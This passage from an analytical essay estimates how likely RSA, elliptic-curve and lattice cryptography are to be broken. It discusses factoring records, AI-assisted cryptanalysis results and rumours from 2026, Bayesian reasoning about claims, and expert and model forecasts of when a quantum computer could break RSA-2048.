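Oddly, the schemes NIST chose failed at a higher rate than the larger group that had survived. Researchers probably spent more effort attacking schemes still under consideration, so some rejected schemes may look sound only because nobody tried again to break them. NIST may also have favoured efficient schemes, which tend to leave less margin for error. Bernstein warned that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

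The 48 percent can't serve as a base rate for RSA or AES. Many of the submissions were new in 2017 and had never faced outside attack, whereas RSA had faced it for forty years. Bernstein also counts theoretical breaks, which puts SHA-1's failure in 2005 rather than 2017. His percentages therefore aren't comparable with the 1.4 percent a year above, which counts only practical breaks.

His figures are more useful for showing how risk changes with age. In the first round, which lasted little more than a year, 21 of the 69 submissions failed, or 30 percent. Over roughly the next four and a half years, 12 of the remaining 48 failed, or about 6 percent a year. Some of that drop must be because the weakest designs failed first. The lattice schemes that NIST standardized were among the same 69 submissions, although the problems they are based on are older. A reasonable starting estimate for their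 failure rate is below 6 percent a year, but above the rate for a system that has survived for forty years.

### The slow erosion of RSA

RSA has weakened steadily since its invention in 1977 but has never collapsed. That year Rivest estimated, for a magazine column, that factoring a 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it in 1994. Algorithms and computers had both improved by then, and they have kept improving since.

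| Date | Largest RSA challenge number factored | Average gain per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | 426 bits | |
| August 1999 | 512 bits | 16 bits |
| December 2009 | 768 bits | 25 bits |
| February 2020 | 829 bits | 6 bits |
| September 2026 | 896 bits | 10 bits |

The last row covers two records. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, RSA-260, on 3 September 2026. Scientific American first reported that he had apparently used no AI, but in a later write-up he credited Devin, the company's AI coding agent, with helping to write the software and organize the computing. The work took about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at roughly $414,000, according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Sixteen days after Lu's factorization, Weis published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*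 (2026). He had used Anthropic's Claude to find them. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

The two records came within sixteen days of each other, but nobody had published a new one for six and a half years before that. Over that whole period the average gain was 10 bits a year, less than half the pace of the 2000s, so the two records are weak evidence that a collapse has begun. Lu and the agents used a known factoring algorithm and made it run much better on modern hardware. He estimates that they cut the computation needed for its most demanding stage about tenfold.

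Even a tenfold saving leaves the keys in use far out of reach. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, calculates that an 862-bit key has about 74 bits of security. A 2,048-bit key is usually rated at 112 bits, so factoring one should take 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, times as much work. At Lu's prices that would cost more than $100 quadrillion, around a thousand years of the world's economic output. Bringing the cost down to what he paid would take more than eleven further tenfold savings. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, likewise puts RSA-2048 out of reach of ordinary computers.

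Keys of 1,024 bits are in a worse position. Ivezic reports Weis's view that they are now vulnerable to many organizations with large collections of GPUs. In September 2026, researchers forged RSA signatures without recovering the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes the technique as practical against 1,024-bit keys. In some uses, the safety margin of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys is also smaller than researchers had estimated. In November, AI agents working with cryptographers found ways to make such forgeries and factor 1,024-bit keys with fewer resources, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Kovacs adds that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. The forgeries matter because factoring records measure only one way of attacking RSA.

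Defenders have handled this erosion well on the whole, though not at first. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, found that the Netscape browser of March 1999 trusted a certificate authority with a 512-bit key. Researchers factored a 512-bit number five months later, but Netscape kept the authority on its list until 2002. Defenders did better with 1,024-bit keys, which they phased out on the web more than a decade ago. Nobody has publicly factored one yet. Regular factoring records made the early phase-out possible. Nadia Heninger, who worked on the 829-bit record, told SciTechDaily that researchers need such records to update their recommendations on key sizes.

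Longer keys help only when an attack erodes a scheme's security rather than destroying it. Rainbow's designers could have enlarged its keys, though this would have made an already bulky scheme bulkier. No practical key length would have saved SIKE, because the work needed for the attack grows too slowly with the size of the key. A slow rise in the largest key broken is therefore a good guide to when a 1,024-bit key will fail, but not to whether somebody will find a much better method next year.

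### When the attackers change

Elliptic curves have the best record of the public-key methods in wide use. Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz proposed them independently in 1986 and 1987. Bernstein (2025) says in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?* that they have kept their security level "much better than alternatives" and so inspire more confidence. That record is a good reason for confidence as long as future attackers resemble past ones.

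A simple model shows how much depends on that condition. If all we know about RSA is that it has survived 49 years of attack, one rule of thumb puts the chance that it fails during the next period of work at the new effort divided by the past and new effort combined. If next year brings as much effort as an average past year, the chance is 1 in 50, or 2 percent. If AI makes next year's effort equal to ten average years, the chance is 10 in 59, or 17 percent. The figure of ten is invented, and the model overstates the risk to RSA by treating all effort as equally useful. A thousand agents trying variations on the same known ideas are not worth a thousand years of independent thought. Even so, effort is a better measure than years, as shown by SIKE, which went a decade without a successful attack before it was broken.

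The public results of 2026 offer early evidence of how well AI attacks cryptography. AI did its most serious damage to HAWK, a design only four years old. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* reports that Claude also made the best theoretical attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster, equivalent to a loss of 8 to 10 bits of security. AI agents made attacks on RSA more efficient at key lengths that the web had already abandoned. AI did much more damage to the new scheme than to the old ones, as human attackers had before. That is mildly reassuring about the old systems, but there are only a handful of results, the AI models are improving quickly, and the laboratories choose what to publish.

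A quantum computer would change what attackers can do more completely, because forty years of attacks run on ordinary computers are no evidence of how well a system would resist Shor's algorithm. Elliptic-curve cryptography would probably be broken before RSA. Its keys can be short because it has resisted ordinary attacks so well, and breaking a shorter key takes a smaller quantum computer.

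## How can a probability be put on one particular claim?

A base rate describes a whole group of claims, but each new claim comes with evidence of its own, such as a paper, a demonstration or a rumour. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest with odds instead of percentages. If 2 percent of claims of some kind are true, one is true for every 49 that are false, so the odds are 1 to 49. The rule then takes a single multiplication:

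odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Odds of 10 to 49 convert back to a probability of 10 / (10 + 49), or about 17 percent.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Somebody claims to have a practical break of a widely used signature scheme, and 2 percent of such claims have been true, so the odds start at 1 to 49. A respected cryptographer then says she has seen the attack work. If she is ten times as likely to say this when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 10 to 49, and the probability to about 17 percent. Next, a newspaper reports that an unnamed expert has confirmed the attack. If this report is five times as likely when the claim is true, the odds become 50 to 49, a probability of about 51 percent.

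Multiplying by five is right only if the newspaper made its own inquiries. If its unnamed expert is the same cryptographer, the report would have appeared even if she was mistaken, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17 percent. A reader usually can't tell whether the newspaper made its own inquiries. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that it relied on her alone, and that a newspaper making its own inquiries would run the story half the time if the claim were true and a tenth of the time if it were false. The chance of seeing the report is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 if the claim is true and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, which raises the probability from 17 percent to 18.

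Reports of a claim often share a source. In *Cryptopocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht traces a tweet, a Guardian article and an endorsement by Elon Musk, all from the last days of November 2026, to one sentence on Scott Aaronson's blog. If he is right, the three are not independent confirmations.

It is also easy to forget to ask how often the evidence would appear if the claim were false. If an anonymous post about a laboratory breaking RSA would appear 90 percent of the time after a real break and 60 percent of the time without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the post raises a 2 percent probability only to 3 percent. Plenty of events that November could have prompted such a post without a real break. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) describes one, the release of six AI-generated papers from Google Research about the best known factoring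 method. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency-wallet maker Ledger, pointed out that the papers proved how long the existing method takes, without the unproved assumptions that earlier estimates had needed, but did not make it any faster.

Evidence can lower a probability too. Suppose critics ask the person who claims to have the signature attack to forge a signature on a harmless message, and he refuses. If a refusal is five times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the odds of 50 to 49 fall back to 10 to 49. The refusal counts for less if he has a good reason to keep the method secret.

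Nobody can look these ratios up, so people can choose them afterwards to suit the answer they want. Writing down in advance what would count as evidence helps prevent this. The newsletter behind America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) did so with a four-step scale: "low" for rumour only, "mixed" for a published method or a laboratory's statement, "credible" for a method that outside cryptographers have checked or a repeatable demonstration, and "confirmed" for real-size keys broken in a way that others can repeat. On 29 November the rating was "low". The claim's probability depends on the starting odds as well as on the evidence this scale rates.

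### Two starting points for one rumour

The rumour that an AI company had broken RSA belongs to at least two reference classes. One is public claims to have broken RSA, which have a very poor record, so 1 percent might be a fair starting probability. Another is mathematical results announced by leading AI laboratories, which have a very good record, so 95 percent might be fair. Evidence that is ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false raises the 1 percent to 9 percent and the 95 percent to 99.5 percent. Two people who start from different classes could therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still reach opposite conclusions.

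Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Every case belongs to many groups at once, and no formula picks the right one, but the facts of the case can rule some out. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation by 25 November that OpenAI or Anthropic had a fast factoring algorithm, and neither had announced one. A laboratory that announces a theorem risks its reputation on a definite statement that others can check, whereas people who pass on a rumour risk little. The record of rumours about the laboratories' unpublished work is therefore a better guide to this case than the record of announced theorems.

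No published count of those rumours seems to exist, but one example shows that a rumour can be right that there is a result but wrong about what it is. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had solved a key question about the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids flow. According to a post on the blog aggregator Planet Musings, early rumours said the company had solved the equation itself, which would have meant that it understood turbulence.

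A rumour that a laboratory has secretly broken RSA combines two claims that can be estimated separately. Someone might think there is a 90 percent chance that the laboratory has an unpublished result about cryptography and, if it does, a 5 percent chance that the result is a practical break of RSA. The rumour as a whole then has a 4.5 percent chance of being true. Each extra detail is another thing that can be wrong, even though details often make a rumour sound better informed.

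A fact used to set the starting odds must not be counted again as evidence. Somebody who starts from the laboratories' good record can't also multiply by a likelihood ratio for their credibility. Where two reference classes both seem reasonable, the calculation is worth doing from each. If the results would lead to different decisions, the disagreement is about which class to use, and arguing further about the evidence won't settle it.

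### Aaronson's argument from priors

Aaronson (2026) made the best-known case for taking the rumours seriously. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he wrote that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that the laboratories had at least one unpublished bombshell in cryptography. He was much less confident about what it was, and worried that people had garbled the details as they passed them on. Two days later he said he had specific information about one coming result, which would not endanger any deployed system, and only rumours about anything worse.

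Aaronson gave two reasons for not dismissing the worse rumours. Earlier rumours about the laboratories' mathematics had often proved correct. And "just on priors" (before looking at any specific evidence), it would be "astonishing" luck if every current system survived the work of superhuman AI mathematicians "without a scratch".

The Navier–Stokes case weakens the first reason. A good track record for rumours that *something* has happened lends little support to a rumour that one particular thing has happened. Aaronson's doubts about the details amount to the same point.

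The second reason is sound, but it concerns all the systems together. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 10 percent chance of suffering some damage over a certain period. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten escape is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so at least one suffers damage 65 percent of the time. The chance for any particular system is still 10 percent. The argument also holds without AI. Six widely used algorithms are still unbroken. If each failed at the past rate of about 1.4 percent a year, the chance of a practical break within ten years would be 57 percent for at least one of them and 13 percent for any single one.

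We also can't infer from the argument how bad the damage would be or when it would happen. A "scratch" could be anything from a theoretical break that never matters to the loss of a system that banks depend on. Someone could accept the whole argument and expect the first practical break next month or in fifteen years.

Experts disagreed about how much Anthropic's lattice result of 30 November mattered. The method would need an impossibly large quantum computer, but it damaged the theory behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's lattice standards for encryption and signatures. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, called it a huge development but no imminent danger, partly because deployed systems apparently don't rely on these lattice methods alone. He still expects the field to retreat to lattices with less structure, which need larger keys. Recht called the same theorem "a total nothing result".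 Anthropic's announcement, reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, falls between these views. The company had tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat, and it still rated both standards among the strongest public-key algorithms, but its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen. Three other papers it released the same day raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

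The disagreement in this exchange was about how much a theoretical break raises the odds of a practical one later, not about the mathematics. Anthropic's reading seems the most reasonable, since some theoretical breaks have become practical within about a decade and others have not. But that reading rests partly on a failed attempt to extend the attack, and outsiders can't judge how thorough that attempt was.

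The publication also showed that the earlier rumours were almost no evidence about RSA. Many cryptographers had heard about the lattice result, so talk of a cryptographic bombshell would have spread in late November whether or not anybody had broken RSA.

Recht published his dismissal on 1 December. The US warning about cryptography in use came a day later, and Mowshowitz reports that the findings behind it were separate from the papers Anthropic had published. Aaronson's general expectation therefore did better than Recht's view that there was nothing to worry about. But *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) reports that the agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", so the public still did not know which systems were affected, how badly, or how soon it would matter.

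### What a computer-checked proof adds

Many of the laboratories' recent theorems come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step against the rules of logic. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says this gives considerably more certainty than journals normally demand.

In Bayes' rule, a computer-checked proof has an enormous likelihood ratio, because a false theorem almost never has a proof that passes the check. Even a ratio of only 10,000 would raise a claim's probability from 2 percent (odds of 1 to 49) to 99.5 percent. Yilei Chen's 2024 lattice paper had an error in its ninth step, which readers took eight days to find. The proof checker Lean would have rejected that step if Chen had tried to write the argument in it. A computer-checked proof therefore removes the most common reason for doubting a mathematical claim, which is that the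 author may have made a mistake.

The certainty covers only the statement proved, which may differ from the claim in a headline. The method in the lattice result, for example, is "quasi-polynomial", which means that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. Anthropic says that the method is faster than existing ones only at key sizes much larger than those in use, and dramatically slower at the sizes in use.

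A new method can be provably faster than an old one on large enough problems and still pose no practical threat, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the old method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2³⁰⁰ × n^(log₂ n) steps. At size 256, the new method is far slower, taking 2³⁶⁴ steps to the old method's 2²⁵⁶. The two are equal at about size 373, and beyond that the new method's advantage grows very quickly. But at that size each needs about 2³⁷³ steps, which no computer could ever carry out. To judge whether a proved theorem threatens a system, a reader needs the key size and the number of steps at that size. If the theorem gives neither, the proof leaves the practical question open.

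A theorem can be certain and still be weak evidence about a neighbouring question. Aaronson gave unusually explicit numbers for his belief that P ≠ NP. He had lowered his probability from 97 to 95 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture under which some of these problems take exponential time. He completely accepted the proof of VP ≠ VNP and regarded it as one of the great results of his field, but it raised his probability only to 96 percent. His odds went from about 32 to 1 down to 19 to 1, then up to 24 to 1. This implies a likelihood ratio of 1.7 against P ≠ NP for the refutation and about 1.26 in favour for the proof. These ratios are rough, since his figures were casual.

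Failed attacks are also evidence. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July 2026 that, in the best case, AI attacks on new schemes might leave people with real confidence in the problems that survive (quoted in Willison, 2026). Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a scheme has a serious weakness, and an AI search would find such a weakness half the time. If the search finds nothing, the odds of a weakness halve from 1:4 to 1:8, which is a probability of about 11 percent. This works only if laboratories also publish their failures. Otherwise, readers can't distinguish a scheme that survived a thorough search from one that nobody has tried to attack.

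### The chance that the argument is wrong

Experts sometimes offer extremely small probabilities, and these need a further correction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that any calculated risk assumes the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

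where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. An expert's report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion, and there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument has a serious flaw. Suppose also that the risk would be one in 1,000 if it did. The first half of the formula comes to about one in a billion and the second half to one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

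One in 1,000 is probably a low estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite research on biomedical papers suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best ones do, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each step has one chance in 10,000 of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the same reasoning to the courts, recounts that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at a later collider,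 but nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify a number that small as the overall risk.

Cryptographers routinely calculate such probabilities. If an attacker makes 2⁸⁰ guesses at a 128-bit key, the chance that one is right is 2⁻⁴⁸, or less than four in a quadrillion. That is P(X | A), where A includes the assumption that nobody has a better method than guessing. Even a one-in-a-million chance that somebody has a much better method would be hundreds of millions of times larger. So almost all the risk to a well-designed system comes from the chance that a security assumption is false, and making the key harder to guess barely reduces that risk.

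Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. In cryptography, the theory would be that some mathematical problem is hard, and SIKE failed because its problem was not. The model covers what an attacker can see and do. If an attacker can forge RSA signatures without recovering the key, a model that includes only factoring is too weak. The calculation is the estimate of how long the best known attack takes at a given key size. Someone can check one of these and still know little about the others. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the underlying physics, but they left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

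The method is weakest at P(X | not A), because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In the worked example, changing that number from one in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the total from one in a million to two in a billion. The Brookhaven analysis did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found after the collider had been running for five years. Correcting it lowered the estimated risk to under one in a trillion per year. The formula gives good reason to distrust a very small probability, but it can't determine the correct one.

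That leaves rough judgement, which some readers will think worse than no number at all. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who warned about the Challenger space shuttle had no large statistical trials behind them either, and argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own method, and find that even if there were a 90 percent chance that it was wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 percent would keep the estimate at about one in ten million.

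The correction matters much less for probabilities that aren't close to 0 or 100 percent. A 17 percent estimate barely changes if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed. But the correction applies to very high probabilities as well as very low ones, so someone who is 99.9999 percent sure that a system will fail should lower their estimate for the same reason that a confident sceptic should raise theirs.

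Any argument could contain an undetected error, but a second, independent argument helps because both would have to fail. Designers can protect a connection in the same way by combining lattice encryption with an elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker has to defeat both. If each had a 1 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000. But the elliptic-curve layer gives no protection against an attacker with a large quantum computer, so the chance would then go back to 1 percent.

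## How far can expert forecasts be trusted?

Nobody has built a quantum computer that could break RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, and no formula predicts when somebody will. Governments and companies that need a date therefore rely on expert judgement. They most often use the Quantum Threat Timeline, an annual survey that Michele Mosca and Marco Piani conduct for the Global Risk Institute in Canada.

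### The Quantum Threat Timeline

Since 2019 the central question has been how likely someone is to build, within a given number of years, a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* puts the average answer of 26 experts at 28 to 49 percent within ten years and 51 to 70 percent within fifteen.

The gap between 28 and 49 percent says little about how much the experts disagree. Each respondent picks a phrase that stands for a range of probabilities. The lower average takes every answer at the bottom of its range and the higher average takes it at the top. The individual answers are much further apart, as one can work out from the counts that Ivezic (2026) gives in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*

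| Chance within ten years | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 7 |
| 5% to 30% | 6 |
| 30% to 70% | 7 |
| 70% to 95% | 4 |
| 95% to 99% | 1 |
| Above 99% | 1 |

Seven of the 26 experts think the machine is very unlikely to exist by about 2035, while two are nearly certain it will. They agree more about the longer run, with 24 giving it at least a 50% chance within twenty years.

*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gives the higher ten-year average as 31 percent in 2023 and 34 percent in 2024, so the latest figure is a jump of 15 points in a year. Ivezic suspects noise, because the panel is small and two or three people changing their answers could move the average a lot. But one person who moves from the 5–30 range to the 30–70 range raises the higher average by only 1.5 points, so a 15-point rise takes about ten such moves. The panel also shrank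 from 32 people to 26, but even if the six missing people had all answered "below 1 percent", losing them would have lifted the average only to about 42 percent. Unless the panel also gained some new optimists, a good part of the rise must come from people changing their minds.

The change since 2019 is smaller, as experts still put the machine about as many years away as they did then. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) quotes figures that appear to come from the first edition: 22.7 percent of the experts thought the machine likely or highly likely by 2030, and 50 percent by 2035. In the 2025 edition, 23 percent think it likely within ten years and 58 percent within fifteen. The share who think it likely by 2035 has therefore fallen from half the panel to less than a quarter. The Global Risk Institute's statement that the timeline has accelerated is true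 of the last few editions but not of the whole series. Mosca and Piani attribute a dip in the 2022 and 2023 figures to tighter funding and paused research after the pandemic, and regard the new figures as a return to the earlier course.

The panel has gaps. Ivezic counts 12 respondents in Europe, 9 in North America and none in China, although the respondents name China as the likeliest challenger to North America within five years. One earlier edition had 47 participants, according to the Global Risk Institute. People who have spent their careers on quantum computers probably also have more faith in them than other physicists do. The organizers have an interest in the result too. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ, where both authors work, sells products for protection against quantum attacks. None of this makes the answers wrong.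 In its summary of an earlier edition, the Global Risk Institute wrote that experts generally admit they "still do not know when" a threatening machine will exist, and the panel's estimates, which range from below 5 percent to above 99 percent, reflect that uncertainty.

### An extrapolation from 2020

Sevilla and Riedel tried to forecast progress in quantum computing from data rather than opinion. They collected the specifications of 39 superconducting quantum computers built between 2007 and 2020, picked out the record-setters, and extended the trends in size and error rate.

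Sevilla and Riedel combined the trends in size and error rate using the idea of a logical qubit. Physical qubits make errors constantly, so a long calculation needs error correction, in which many physical qubits work together as one reliable logical qubit. The lower the error rate, the fewer physical qubits each logical one needs. Sevilla and Riedel took 4,100 logical qubits as the number needed to break RSA-2048, and their model gave less than a 5 percent chance of reaching it before 2039, with a median date of 2050. They thought the model erred on the optimistic side, since it assumed that exponential progress would continue and ignored the difficulty of improving size and error rate together. They also warned that their results depended heavily on modelling choices. For example, starting from 2014 instead of 2007 made the forecast much more optimistic.

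Sevilla and Riedel's model held the target fixed, which turned out to be its weak point. At one error per thousand operations, their formula requires about 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, or roughly 16 million for the 4,100 logical qubits in their target. By 2025, a published design for the same error rate needed only about 1,400 logical qubits and fewer than a million physical ones. Even if their forecast of the machines had been exactly right, the date could have been off by years.

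Whether a forecast proves right can depend on how it defines success. In their nearer-term forecast, Sevilla and Riedel gave less than a 5 percent chance that anybody would demonstrate fault-tolerant computing with superconducting qubits before 2026. They defined success as one logical qubit with an error rate of one in 10¹⁸. Google's Willow chip later produced a logical qubit that lasted more than twice as long as its best physical one, but it only stored information and its error rate came nowhere near that threshold, so the forecast held by their definition.

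Recent estimates are mostly earlier than theirs. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, has its own model.

| Forecast | By about 2035 | By about 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Riedel (2020) | under 5% | about 5% | about 50% |
| Mosca and Piani's survey (2025) | 28–49% | 51–70% | – |
| *Quantum Horizon* (2026) | about 17% | near 30% | about 60% |

Manufacturers' plans imply even earlier dates. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) extends the companies' published roadmaps and finds that RSA-2048 would be broken in 2034 on IBM's roadmap, 2033 on IonQ's and 2028 on QuEra's. The people who built the calculator call the roadmaps overly optimistic, especially QuEra's. A company's roadmap is partly a sales document, so these dates are better treated as roughly the earliest plausible ones than as forecasts.

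Recent probability estimates for 2035 range from about one in six to one in two, partly because the methods differ. Survey respondents can take account of work in progress that hasn't reached any dataset, but they can also get carried away by it. A model's forecast responds more slowly both to excitement and to real change. The event hasn't happened, so we can't yet tell which method is more accurate. Anyone who needs a single number could reasonably use about 30 percent, and should expect to revise it.

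### Moving closer on paper

The best-documented change in the field is in the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break 2048-bit RSA. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) calculated that 20 million physical qubits would be enough. Gidney (2025) reduced that estimate about twentyfold in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. Both papers assume the same hardware, a flat grid of qubits that each interact only with their neighbours and make one error in a thousand operations, so the reduction came entirely from theoretical work.

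The estimated number of qubits fell partly because of more efficient arithmetic and partly because of better storage. Gidney's design stores 1,280 mostly idle logical qubits, using 430 physical qubits for each. The 131 active ones take 1,352 each. With a working area of about 170,000 physical qubits, the total is 897,864, which he rounds up to a million in case something turns out worse than expected. Storing the idle qubits in the same way as the active ones would have taken another 1.2 million.

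The smaller machine would take about five days, against eight hours for the 2019 design. The total amount of quantum computing, measured in qubits multiplied by days, fell by only a third, from 6.7 million to 4.5 million. The change still matters a great deal, because engineers find it much harder to build a machine twenty times larger than to run one for five days.

Most of the progress since 2019 has come from better designs rather than larger processors. Google's leading chip that year had 53 qubits, so the machine Gidney and Ekerå described was nearly 400,000 times larger. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, say that the most advanced processors today have at most a few hundred. Assuming 300, a million-qubit machine is about 3,300 times larger. The gap has therefore shrunk by a factor of more than 100, with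 better designs contributing a factor of 20 and larger processors a factor of about 6. These figures don't account for qubit quality, which has also improved.

Gidney wrote that he saw no way to save another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware, and within nine months other researchers had changed those assumptions.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
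|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | flat grid, neighbours only |
| Gidney, May 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | the same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | longer-range connections |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days | movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "cat" qubits |

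*The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same error rate but lets qubits interact over longer distances, which allows a much more compact form of error correction. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, a group mainly at Google, doubt that this brings the machine any closer. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), they object that each qubit would need ten connections, in a layout that doesn't fit on a flat chip, and that nobody has a fast enough way to process the error data. They think a larger machine with simpler connections may be easier to build. Gidney, a co-author, has a stake in the larger design, but their objection is fair, because needing a tenth as many qubits doesn't make a machine ten times closer if each qubit is much harder to make.

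Cain and colleagues' design uses atoms, held and moved by lasers, instead of circuits on a chip. It would need only 11,000 to 14,000 atoms if the computation could take years. Researchers have already trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but they did not compute anything with them.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest qubit count of any estimate with a running time of days. Most of its authors work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits, which are designed to resist one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without an error of that kind, which the authors acknowledge is far beyond anything measured so far. If a qubit goes only an hour without one, the computation needs about 45,000 qubits.

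Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that even Gidney's more cautious estimate assumes a perfect grid of qubits. Real chips have some defective qubits, and the estimate leaves out the spare ones needed to work around them.

According to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025. Another thousandfold fall by 2040 would leave a thousand physical qubits, fewer than the 1,400 logical ones that Gidney's design requires, so the fall must slow down well before then. Estimates for elliptic curves may have further to fall, because fewer people have worked on them. Babbush and colleagues have cut the estimate for the curve that Bitcoin uses from about 9 million qubits to under half a million,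 with a running time of minutes. The forecasts in the Quantum Threat Timeline cover only RSA-2048, which may be broken after elliptic curves.

None of these papers gives a date, so they aren't forecasts. Gidney supports a proposed American timetable to phase out vulnerable systems after 2030 and ban them after 2035. He doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he would rather not depend on progress being slow.

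### An abacus and a dog

In a humorous 2025 paper, *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog*, Peter Gutmann of the University of Auckland and Stephan Neuhaus examine what quantum computers have actually factored. The largest number usually credited to Shor's algorithm is 21, factored in 2012, after 15 in 2001. Gutmann and Neuhaus matched both records with a dog that barked three times, since 3 is a factor of each. They replicated the larger claims on a 1981 home computer, which was possible because the experimenters had chosen numbers whose factors were easy to find. Schneier quoted this paper on numbers with suspiciously close factors.

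The joke has a serious argument behind it. If the field had been getting steadily closer to breaking 2,048-bit keys, more than twenty years of work should have produced more than an advance from factoring 15 to factoring 21. If the records are also partly tricks, outsiders have been mistaking staged experiments for progress.

Gutmann and Neuhaus are right about the factoring records, but the largest number factored is a very poor measure of progress in quantum computing, so the records don't show that there has been none. Pappalardo and colleagues explain that breaking a real key takes billions of operations without an error, while a machine without error correction can perform only thousands. Until error correction works well, a laboratory can improve its qubits every year and still factor only very small numbers.

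Once quantum factoring works, the size of the numbers it can factor should grow very quickly. Gidney estimates that breaking a 1,024-bit key takes 742 logical qubits and 1.1 billion of the most resource-intensive operations, while a 2,048-bit key takes 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion of those operations. Breaking the longer key would therefore need a machine less than twice as large, running about six times as long. So anyone who waits for a quantum computer to factor a fairly large number before worrying may get very little warning.

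Pappalardo and colleagues propose a better intermediate test, a 512-bit case of the discrete logarithm problem. Ordinary computers can already solve it, but a quantum computer would have to use every component that an attack on RSA-2048 requires. It would take 6,656 cat qubits, against 22,593 for RSA-2048, so even this test would come fairly late, when the machine was already more than a quarter of the full size.

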